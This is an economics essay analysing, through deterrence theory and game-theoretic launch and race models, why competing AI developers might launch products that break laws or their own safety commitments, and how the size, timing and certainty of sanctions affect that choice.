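# Deliberate rule-breaking at launch by competing AI developers: incentives and enforcement

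## What it would mean for rule-breaking at launch to be an equilibrium

Several AI developers have released products with features that seemed to violate a law, an industry custom or their own published policies. The products grew fast, people harmed or offended by the features protested, and the developers then withdrew part of them. OpenAI's video app Sora 2, which produced clips of copyrighted characters, topped Apple's App Store charts while still invite-only, according to Marketing Magazine's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Launch Sparks Controversy Over Violent and Racist AI Videos*. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, went through a similar cycle after news outlets reported, as Just Security recounts, that it was generating sexualised images of real people, including minors.

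Fortune (2025) quoted a critic of OpenAI as saying, "They're willing to release something and apologize afterwards." The critic was describing one company, but an economist might suspect that any company facing the same rivals and penalties would do the same. If so, launching with the forbidden feature is a competitive equilibrium, and shaming the firm will have little effect, though changing the penalties might have a large one. Whether this is so depends on what the rule was, what the firm knew and what its rivals were doing.

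### Law, custom and promise

A norm here is a rule that outsiders expect a developer to follow. It can be a law, a common industry practice, or a public promise by the developer. A violation at launch is the release of a product with a feature that breaks a norm, even if the developer later withdraws the feature. The penalties differ among the three kinds of norm because different people impose them.

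When the rule is a law, its text often sets the penalty for breaking it. Under US copyright law (17 U.S.C. § 504, *Remedies for infringement*), a court can ordinarily award up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the copyright owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the court may award as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing. A firm that infringed a thousand works would therefore face at most $30 million, or at most $150 million if the court found the infringement wilful.

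A firm that breaks a mere custom faces no court penalty, but it may lose customers, partners and investors. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured this kind of loss in finance by studying how share prices moved when British regulators announced penalties against firms. The British enforcement process involved only one public announcement, which gave full information on the penalty, so the reputational part of the fall in share price was easier to isolate. That part was on average almost nine times the fine, but it appeared only where the misconduct had hurt people who trade with the firm, such as customers and investors. Where the misconduct had hurt third parties, the announcement had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. In the abstract of the version published in 2017, the researchers claim only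 that harm to third parties brings no reputational loss, which is the safer reading. Writing for VoxEU, they concluded that penalties for harming third parties should be much greater than penalties for harming customers or investors.

The sample consisted of firms that had broken financial rules, so applying the result to AI is an inference, though a worrying one. Many of those who objected to Sora 2 and Grok were people who owned the characters or appeared in the images, not paying customers. If AI customers behave like those of the sampled firms, the market will punish a developer far more for a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations than for one that humiliates strangers.

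A developer can rewrite its own promise before breaking it, which it cannot do with a statute. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its 2023 framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, and Semafor reported that the pause pledge was gone. Openly revising a promise is not the same as violating it at launch, but it gives a firm an easy way out of the commitment.

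OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

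Voluntary commitments can also become law. When Anthropic (2026) explained its revision, it pointed out that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish risk frameworks of the kind companies first adopted voluntarily. OpenAI now keeps a separate document for those legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its voluntary one. A firm might therefore be fined for a lapse that would only have embarrassed it a year earlier.

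### Aim, accepted risk and mistake

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four grades of wrongdoing by state of mind. People act *purposely* when they consciously aim at the forbidden conduct or result. They act *knowingly* when they are aware that their conduct is of the forbidden kind, or practically certain that the forbidden result will follow. They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when they fail to notice such a risk but should have.

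Three states of mind are enough to describe rule-breaking at product launches. A firm may intend the breach because it is the selling point, accept a known risk of a breach because it has other reasons to launch, or make a mistake. "Deliberate" covers intended breaches, and accepted risks where the firm thought a breach was likely. The Code similarly treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't. A firm that saw a one-in-ten chance of breaking a rule and launched anyway may have been reckless, but it was not deliberate in this sense.

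Under the Code's default rule, people can be guilty without knowing that their conduct was illegal, as long as they knew what they were doing. The equilibrium claim also requires that developers weigh the likely penalty against the gain. Where the law is unclear, a developer may know that its model draws a studio's characters and sincerely believe that this is legal. Such a developer has not made that comparison, so its conduct is little evidence of whether penalties are too low.

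Internal warnings are the obvious evidence that a firm broke a rule deliberately, and they are strongest when they reached the person who decided and the launch went ahead unchanged. Timing can also suggest intent. The newsletter Think Intelligence, summarising a New York Times investigation of Meta's plans for face recognition in smart glasses, reported that employees had acknowledged significant "safety and privacy risks", and that internal documents discussed a rollout during political turmoil, when civil society groups would be too distracted to object. Meta had not launched the feature at that point, and a newsletter's summary is weak evidence. But if a firm carried out a plan like that, it would be hard to explain the violation as a mistake.

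Warnings alone don't show that a developer expected a breach, because a large company lists risks for many products and may not think each one likely. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that OpenAI's own safety document for Sora 2 named misuse of people's likenesses as an area of continuing risk. This shows that OpenAI knew about the risk, but not how likely it thought the misuse was.

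The speed of correction is even more ambiguous, because a firm that had planned from the start to take the growth and then retreat would fix the product as quickly as one that had made an honest mistake. The content of the fix is a better guide. If the firm switched on a filter it had already built, it could have launched with the filter on. A mistake is easier to believe if its engineers had to invent the filter after seeing what users did. The critic in Fortune took the harsher view of OpenAI, calling many of the problems design choices that the company could have made before release. Creative Bloq left open whether the company's leaders had failed to predict the reaction or were testing how far they could go. Outsiders often can't tell which is true until a lawsuit or a leak reveals the firm's internal records.

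### Best replies and equilibria

The term "equilibrium" comes from game theory and can be explained with a swap of caps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other, and each would most like to have both. Suppose each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

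| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

A *best reply* is the choice that gets a player the most, given what the other does. If Rose gives, Bill does best by keeping, getting 3 instead of 2. If Rose keeps, Bill still does best by keeping, getting 1 instead of 0. Keeping is therefore a *dominant choice* for Bill, meaning that it is best whatever Rose does, and the same is true for Rose. When both keep, each is making a best reply to the other, so neither can gain by changing alone. Such an outcome is an *equilibrium*. But both end with 1, when they would each have had 2 if both had given. A *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which both players have a dominant choice but are worse off when both make it than if they had cooperated.

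Rule-breaking can be an equilibrium even if it is not a dominant choice, meaning one that is best whatever rivals do. If breaking a rule benefits a developer only when its rivals break it too, universal compliance and universal violation are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the others to do. A rule-breaking equilibrium also need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players themselves would be better off if they all cooperated. When AI developers break a norm, much of the harm may fall on authors, actors or people in photographs, and the developers may be content for everyone to break it, in which case none of them has a reason to ask for stricter enforcement.

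Two further features of real markets, the option of staying out and repeated play, can undo this bleak result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a version of the game in which a player may decline to take part and receive a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because either player would rather leave. A company with other profitable products can leave a market this way, but a start-up with one app cannot. Repeated play also changes the incentives. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950, the players did not defect every time. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, observed that in a game with no fixed end, it can be an equilibrium to cooperate until the other player defects and to defect from then on. Developers launch products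 year after year, so they have reason to consider whether a rival will retaliate later.

### What the claim requires

A penalty affects a developer's decision through the *expected sanction*, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it and discounted for the years before payment. Jeremy Bentham and others analysed deterrence in economic terms in the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker revived the approach in the twentieth. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) wrote that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

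Suppose a firm faces a possible fine of $100 million, puts the chance of paying it at 30 per cent, and expects payment four years after launch. If it discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the expected sanction is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 100}{1.1^4} \approx 20.5 \text{ million dollars.}$$

A start-up that discounts at 30 per cent a year, because its survival depends on having cash now, would value the same fine at about $10.5 million. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising the punishment. In the plain formula, doubling either has the same effect.

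For a violation at launch to be an equilibrium choice of the deliberate kind, four things have to hold:

1. The firm knew that a breach was likely.
2. It gained on its rivals, in users, data, revenue or investment.
3. The expected sanction, as the firm could judge it on the day of launch, was smaller than that gain.
4. Complying alone, while its rivals carried on as they did, would have left it worse off.

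Knowledge is on the list because the claim concerns deliberate conduct, though game theory does not require it. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, players with higher payoffs multiply, and a market could fill up with rule-breakers in the same way without anyone calculating anything. The last two requirements sound alike, but a developer can meet one without meeting the other. It might profit from a violation when it would have made more by licensing the characters and launching a month later.

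The fourth requirement is the hardest to establish because it concerns a launch that never happened, though developers have offered some testimony. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the company's change of approach to "a collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic has also adopted commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These commitments, like OpenAI's clause about rivals, describe a firm whose best reply depends on what the others do, so an equilibrium in which everybody complies is still possible.

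One reason to discount the testimony is that a firm that wants looser obligations has an interest in describing itself as trapped. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and its record is partly evidence against the testimony. It reported that it had put its stricter safeguards into effect alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. It doubted that this would remain true of the more demanding safeguards to come.

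One profitable violation does not prove an equilibrium. The firm may have been lucky, taking a risk that was not worth taking given what it knew at launch. Its rivals may have complied and done just as well. Or the firm may have profited only because no one else broke the rule, in which case the profit would vanish if its rivals did the same. Conversely, a violation that ended in a ruinous fine may still have been the best reply to what the firm could foresee.

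Even a full description of the incentives may not settle whether rule-breaking is an equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can race ahead of a slowly advancing safety threshold or pause to let it catch up, and either racing or pacing can be the equilibrium. Faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Under one set of assumptions, however, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development can. The model concerns the speed of development, not broken rules, but it suggests that competition alone is not enough to show what the equilibrium is.

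### Five points of comparison

Three AI cases can test the claim: Sora 2, Grok, and Anthropic's and Meta's use of pirated books as training data. The same five points apply to each.

- **How clear the rule was.** A firm can hardly have known that it was probably breaking a rule that nobody could state, and a vague rule also lowers the chance of a penalty.
- **What the firm knew.** Warnings, approvals and the timing of the launch bear on this, and so does whether a safer version was ready.
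- **What it gained, and for how long.** Downloads that vanish within a month are a poor head start. Training data may go on paying after the firm has deleted the files, because the model has already learned from them.
- **What it paid, and when.** The sum matters less than its size beside the gain and the delay before payment. What the firm eventually paid may also differ greatly from what it had reason to expect.
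- **What rivals did.** They may have copied the violation, held back, or already been doing the same thing. A rival that complied and lost no ground is the best available evidence against the fourth requirement, however much the violator earned.

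## The launch decision as a game between two developers

### Becker's condition

Becker, whose essay first appeared in 1968, analysed an offence as a gamble. An offender earns an income $Y$ from the offence, counting any satisfaction it brings as well as money. With probability $p$ a court convicts, and the offender then loses $f$, the money equivalent of the punishment. The expected utility of offending is

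$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ is the utility the offender gets from a given amount of money. Someone who cares only about the average result is *risk-neutral*, and for that person the expression reduces to $Y - pf$.

Becker did not discount fines for delay, although he did discount the earnings that a prisoner gives up, and he thought that people who give little weight to future consequences were probably harder to deter. With delay added, a risk-neutral firm violates a rule when

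$$g > S, \qquad S = \frac{pF}{(1+r)^t}.$$

Here $g$ is what the firm gains by violating instead of complying. $S$ is the expected sanction, calculated from the penalty $F$, the chance $p$ of having to pay it, the yearly discount rate $r$ and the number of years $t$ between launch and payment.

Real firms may like or dislike risk. Becker showed that raising the probability of punishment $p$ by some percentage deters more than raising the fine by the same percentage if the offender likes risk, and less if the offender dislikes it. Judges commonly believe that certainty of punishment matters more than severity. This can be true only if offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments.

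*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a worked example of the condition, based on Indian data-protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that doesn't comply risks a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees, the maximum for inadequate safeguards, and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, the expected cost is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. The company complies if that chance is above about 3 per cent. On these figures the fine is already large enough, and the more likely cause of non-compliance is a regulator with too few staff to detect breaches. Armour and colleagues found no reputational loss when the victims are third parties, but even without that loss the expected cost would be 375 million rupees.

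But this company gains only the money it would have spent on compliance. A developer that launches with a forbidden feature may also take customers from a rival, and the number depends on what the rival launches.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to launch competing products, and each can comply with a norm or violate it. The payoffs below are illustrative profits, in millions of dollars.

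| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A 100, B 100 | A 70, B 140 − S |
| **A violates** | A 140 − S, B 70 | A 95 − S, B 95 − S |

If B complies, A earns 140 − S by violating and 100 by complying, so A violates when S is below 40. If B violates, A earns 95 − S by violating and 70 by complying, so A violates when S is below 25. B faces the same choice, so the outcome depends on whether S is below 25, between 25 and 40, or above 40.

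When the sanction S is below 25, violating is the dominant choice for both developers, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With S at 20, each earns 75, compared with 100 if both had complied, but either would earn only 70 by complying alone. Raising the sanction from zero to 20 therefore makes both firms poorer without changing their behavior, although a regulator collecting the fines might think that enforcement was working.

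**When S is between 25 and 40, exactly one developer violates.** With S at 30, the violator earns 110 and the complier 70. The violator would drop to 100 by complying, and the complier would drop to 65 by violating, so neither gains by switching. Either A violates and B complies, or the reverse. Both outcomes are *pure* equilibria, meaning that each developer chooses one action for certain. Each would prefer to be the violator, and the one that ships first can secure that role by violating, because the other's best reply is then to comply. If neither can move first, there is also an equilibrium in which each violates with probability (40 − S)/15. At S = 30 that probability is two-thirds, so both violate four times in nine.

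**When S is above 40, both comply.** Even a developer whose rival complies would earn less than 100 by violating.

In the middle range, a developer complies because its rival has already broken the rules and a second violation would no longer be profitable. In AI cases that fall in this range, one developer's compliance therefore does not show that the violator had a choice. What the complying developer lost is better evidence on that question.

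*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives* (2026) models a close parallel, in which drug companies compete to be first to market. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma when the penalty is larger than the cost of compliance but smaller than that cost plus the advantage of beating the rival. If compliance costs 10 and the advantage is 15, penalties between 10 and 25 lead both companies to cut corners even though both would prefer that neither did. If the penalty is below 10, they would rather both cut corners than both comply.

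In the AI game, by contrast, the developers lose when both violate the rules, even without a penalty, because each earns 95 instead of 100. That might be realistic if scandals put customers off the whole industry. If the harm falls mainly on strangers, 105 might be a better guess than 95. The developers would then prefer both violating to both complying if S were below 5.

This does not show that S should be above 40. Becker aimed to minimise the total loss to society, and he argued that a fine should reflect the harm done and the cost of catching the offender. Offences that bring more gain than harm would then continue. But here the violator's gain overstates the benefit. The violator gains 40, but 30 of that comes from its rival, so one violation raises the developers' combined profit, before any sanction, only from 200 to 210. If the violation does more than 10 of harm to everyone else,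 it is a net loss, although it would still be profitable for the violator at any S below 40.

### When expectations decide

Now suppose a developer that complies while its rival violates earns 50 instead of 70. This could happen, for instance, if customers prefer the product with the most users. If the rival complies, violating is still more profitable only when S is below 40. If the rival violates, violating is now more profitable when 95 − S is greater than 50, which means when S is below 45.

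| Expected sanction | Lone complier earns 70 | Lone complier earns 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | Both violate | Both violate |
| 25 to 40 | Exactly one violates | Both violate |
| 40 to 45 | Both comply | Both comply, or both violate |
| Above 45 | Both comply | Both comply |

When S = 42, each developer earns 100 if both comply, and a developer that violated alone would earn 98. If both violate, each earns 53, and a developer that complied alone would earn 50. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, even though each developer earns nearly twice as much when both comply. A developer will violate if it thinks the chance that its rival will violate is greater than (S − 40)/5, which is 40 per cent at S = 42. At S = 44 the threshold is 80 per cent, so a developer would violate only if it were fairly sure that its rival would too.

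In this range, a credible promise to comply can partly replace a fine. The clauses in which OpenAI and Anthropic tie some of their safeguards to what rivals do make sense here, since a developer that is confident its rivals will comply has no reason to violate. The same clauses could also spread a violation, because a rumour that one firm is about to drop a safeguard gives the others a reason to drop theirs. A regulator could end the bad equilibrium by temporarily raising S above 45. Once everyone expected compliance, it could return S to 42 without violations resuming.

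The same trap can arise in the original game, where the lone complier earns 70, if the regulator has too few staff. Suppose a lone violator faces an S of 42, but two violators split the regulator's attention and face 21 each. If its rival complies, a firm earns 98 by violating, which is less than the 100 it earns by complying. If its rival violates, it earns 74 by violating, which is more than the 70 it earns by complying. The penalty therefore deters a firm from violating alone but not from violating alongside its rival.

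### Late payment

Let F be 60, p be 0.5, r be 0.3 and t be 3. Then

$$S = \frac{0.5 \times 60}{1.3^3} = \frac{30}{2.197} \approx 13.7.$$

If the firm had to pay on the day of launch, S would be 30, and in the original game exactly one developer would violate. A three-year delay brings S below 25, and both do. To deter both developers, S has to reach 40, which requires

$$F = \frac{40 \times 2.197}{0.5} \approx 176.$$

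This is almost three times the assumed fine and more than four times the 40 that the violator would gain. The fine needed for deterrence depends on the delay and the discount rate as follows, with p still at 0.5.

| Years until payment | Fine needed at r = 10% | Fine needed at r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 88 | 104 |
| 3 | 106 | 176 |
| 5 | 129 | 297 |

Greater certainty can't fully make up for the delay. Even if a fine of 60 is certain to arrive in three years, S is only about 27, and one developer still violates.

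A discount rate of 30 per cent is high but suits a firm in a race. Money available during the race buys computing power, engineers and users, which may determine who survives. A firm that might not survive also discounts a fine because it may never have to pay it. If investors require a return of 10 per cent a year and the firm has a 15 per cent chance of failing in any given year, the combined discount rate is about 30 per cent (1.1/0.85 is roughly 1.3).

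An impatient firm discounts its gains as well as the fine. Suppose the head start brings in 20 in the first year and shrinks by 35 per cent a year after that. It is then worth 40 to a firm that discounts at 30 per cent a year, and about 49 to one that discounts at 10 per cent. The more patient firm therefore has more to gain from a violation, but it also gives more weight to the distant fine. A fine of about 130 would deter the patient firm, compared with 176 for the impatient one, so the second effect is stronger here. Impatience makes violations more attractive only because most of the gain arrives before the fine. If a head start took ten years to pay off, impatience could make violations less attractive.

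### How long a head start lasts

The 40 that a lone violator gains is an assumption, and it would be too high if head starts faded quickly. If the head start in the example above halved every year, it would be worth 32.5, and a smaller sanction would cancel the gain.

*First-Mover Advantages*, a review by Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), identifies three sources of advantage for firms that enter a market first. A pioneer may stay ahead in technology by learning faster or winning patents, it may take scarce resources before others can get them, and its customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch. Later entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want, exploit a new generation of technology, or move while the pioneer is slow to change its habits. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 chapter by the same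 researchers, also discusses network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

Some of the evidence favours pioneers. Among money-market funds, which are easy to copy, first movers had an average market share of 29.2 per cent, second movers 19.2 per cent and third movers 5.7 per cent. Evidence on profit is more mixed. In one large sample, pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

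Rivals also respond much faster than they used to. A study of 46 major product innovations found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's cost.

Even these figures may overstate how well pioneers do, because failed firms tend to drop out of the data. Golder and Tellis traced the history of 36 product categories and found that 47 per cent of pioneers had failed. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", as quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review article *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The same article describes European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks but lost their advantage in market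 share and profit when the third generation arrived.

These studies concern firms that entered a market early, and few of those firms had to break a rule to do it. If the findings carry over, a head start in AI should usually be short. Lieberman and Montgomery report that pioneers are easiest to overtake when technology improves quickly and customers agree on what counts as better, which describes the market for AI models fairly well. An app for sharing videos with friends might keep its users longer because of network effects. But in a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, although they helped in the more radical and technologically intense categories.

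Deterrence depends on the head start that a developer expects. In the 1990s, internet companies raced to be first without asking what would keep them ahead. A developer that likewise overestimates the value of being first might expect 140 from violating alone when the true figure is 110. With S at 20, it would expect to earn 120, end up with 90, and wish it had complied. The violation would be deliberate and prompted by competition, but it would not be a best reply to the true payoffs. A regulator might prevent some such violations just by publishing how quickly earlier violators lost their lead.

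### The race to be first

So far the two developers have chosen only whether to break the rules, but they also choose when to launch. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that decide when to adopt an innovation and can see what their rivals do. They showed that with two firms, the threat of a rival adopting first can drive the leader's profit down to the follower's.

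Suppose two developers, A and B, could both launch a video app lawfully in December. The first to launch gains 40 over the other. Launching earlier means going without licences or filters, and the resulting faults and angry partners reduce the leader's gain by 8 for each month before December. If A plans to launch in December, B can launch in November and still gain 32. A would then prefer October. The undercutting continues until July, when the losses from launching five months early cancel the gain of 40 and the leader does no better than a follower who waits until December.

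A developer may therefore break a rule under intense competitive pressure and gain nothing from it. Its poor profits would not prove that the launch was a mistake, since they could be poor because both firms were trying to be first. The example also suggests that a sanction can be useful even if it is too small to stop the violation. An expected sanction of 24 for launching without licences would leave only 16 to compete for, and the race would end in October instead of July.

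Pre-emption is not inevitable. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from going first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, which is better for them. With a third competitor, profits need not be equal. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe later models in which the follower earns more than the leader, for example because its product keeps improving while it waits. A developer in that position would prefer its rival to launch first and face the lawsuits.

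A short lead also matters less if the trailing firm can jump ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start can make rivals give up. A trailing firm that can leapfrog the leader has a reason to keep competing. The temptation to break a rule to gain a few weeks should therefore be greatest where leapfrogging is hard.

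Some developers may also want to be first for reasons other than profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "saviour premium" in a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of launching, $D$ the damage from a disaster, and $\pi$ the chance that a developer's system is safe. A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival will try to go first once the prize reaches

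$$V^* = \frac{I - D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})}{\pi_{\text{self}}}.$$

With $I = 10$ and $D = 20$, a developer that puts its own chance of being safe at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 has a threshold of 10. If it thought the rival equally safe, the threshold would be 12.5. If each developer believes it is the safer one, both thresholds fall, even though at least one developer must be wrong. A fine that exceeds the profit from going first may not deter a developer that thinks the rival's launch would be a catastrophe.

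### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't pay a fine larger than its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that a person with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. He gives the corporate example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility can lose at most $100 million, it may build a plant that it would reject if it had to bear the full loss.

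In the game, this means replacing F with the firm's assets whenever the assets are smaller. Suppose a start-up will have 100 available when the judgment comes. With p at 0.5, r at 0.3 and t at 3, the highest possible S is about 22.8. That is below 25, so the start-up will violate whatever its rival does, and raising F from 200 to 2,000 would not change that. Raising p to 0.9 and collecting after one year would lift S to about 69, which is more than enough to deter it. An asset cap can therefore make the chance of punishment matter more than its size, even for a firm that does not seek risk.

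By leaving one firm undeterred, the cap can also lead richer rivals to violate. In the version of the game in which a lone complier earns 50, suppose an established company faces an S of 42 while the start-up faces 22.8. The established company would comply if it expected the start-up to comply. But it knows that the start-up can't be deterred, so it would earn 53 by violating and 50 by complying, and it violates too.

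The type of liability also affects whether a firm takes precautions. Under *strict liability* a firm pays for any harm it causes, and under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a firm with assets of 40 might cause harm of 100. A precaution costing 10 would reduce the chance of harm from 50 to 30 per cent, which is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm by 20. Under strict liability the firm expects to lose 20 without the precaution (half of 40) and 22 with it (10 plus 30 per cent of 40), so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the liability, so the firm pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20. Shavell proved this result in general, though even a negligence rule fails to induce care when a firm has very few assets.

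Shavell also considered requiring firms to carry liability insurance, so that they pay for expected harm through their premiums. But if insurers can't see how careful a firm is, insurance may make it more careless. Insurance is also an odd remedy for deliberate rule-breaking, since a court may refuse to uphold an insurance contract that covers conduct contrary to public policy. Another remedy he considered, a minimum level of assets, would keep out firms that can't pay, but also some that should be allowed to operate. His example is a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returned to both remedies and found the same kind of trade-off.

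The law can also make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes, which helps if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. Regulators can impose safety requirements before the activity begins. Criminal penalties remain available when an offender cannot pay, and Becker argued that other punishments need to supplement fines where the harm exceeds the offender's resources.

### What the game leaves out

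The two developers choose once, at the same time, and know each other's payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes static games like this one from races in which firms watch their rivals and respond, and its model includes a lag between building a capability and deploying it. In a real market, a developer may not know what a rival has built until the rival launches it. Because the game has only one launch, a rival cannot retaliate at a later one.

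The probability of punishment is fixed in the game, but regulators respond to what firms do. In the inspection game in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives*, a regulator gains from inspecting only if the share of firms that violate the rules, multiplied by the benefit of catching one, exceeds the cost of an inspection. If an inspection costs 2 and catching a violator is worth 10, the regulator stops inspecting once fewer than 20 per cent of firms violate. Firms then face less risk of punishment, and violations rise again. A regulator that inspects only when it gains from doing so can therefore limit violations but not eliminate them, unless it commits to inspecting even when it expects to find nothing.

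The people harmed by the violation aren't players either. They affect the outcome only if they sue, complain or stop buying, which changes S or the profits. The game also leaves out fines that grow while a violation continues, and orders to give up the gain, which would reduce the 140 directly.

Perhaps the game's most important omission is that a developer can withdraw the feature after launch. Suppose a developer would face an S of 45 if it alone broke the rule and kept the feature. It would earn 100 + 40 − 45 = 95, less than the 100 from complying, so it complies. Now suppose it can withdraw the feature after a month of protest. It keeps 30 of the 40 it would have gained, because many of the new users stay, and the regulator reduces the expected sanction to 15 because the developer corrected the violation quickly. Violating then earns 100 + 30 − 15 = 115, which is more than complying.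 Leniency towards firms that apologise and withdraw quickly can therefore make a temporary violation profitable even when the sanction would deter a permanent one.

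## Models of AI races, and how people and language models play them

In the launch game, each developer makes one decision, and the only deterrent is a sanction. AI safety researchers have mostly modelled a longer race, in which a developer gains speed by skipping safety work but risks wrecking its own product. These models don't include a law, but a developer skips a precaution for much the same reason that it breaks a norm. Researchers have had both people and language models play one of these races.

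### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *enmity* $e$ measures how much a team minds losing. At $e = 1$, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

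Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same $s$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

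$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they return to complete safety.

More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team can see the others' capabilities. The leader then needs to cut safety only enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake. A leader that is ahead by $\Delta$ chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, so safety falls as the lead narrows. In the example with two teams and $e = 1$, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

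*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a contract that obliges the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lowering the enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms consider the donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity is then multiplied by $0.5/(1 - 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.625$, and a leader with $\Delta = 0.5$ and $e = 1$ raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. In this model, firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the launch game, such a clause would reduce the gain from violating instead of raising the sanction.

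In both models the winner loses everything in a disaster, so even a selfish team has some reason to be careful. A developer whose product humiliates strangers may lose very little, so it could have much less reason to be careful.

### A race with many rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which two teams choose between SAFE and UNSAFE development each round. SAFE costs 1 and advances a team by one step, while UNSAFE costs nothing and advances it by $v > 1$ steps. The teams share a market benefit $b$ each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete $W$ steps wins a prize $B$, which the teams split if they tie. A team that always plays UNSAFE has a probability $q$ of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. In any round, a team that plays UNSAFE may also be found out and earn nothing from the market that round.

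With $b = 4$ and $v = 1.5$, and no chance of being found out, a single round pays as follows.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

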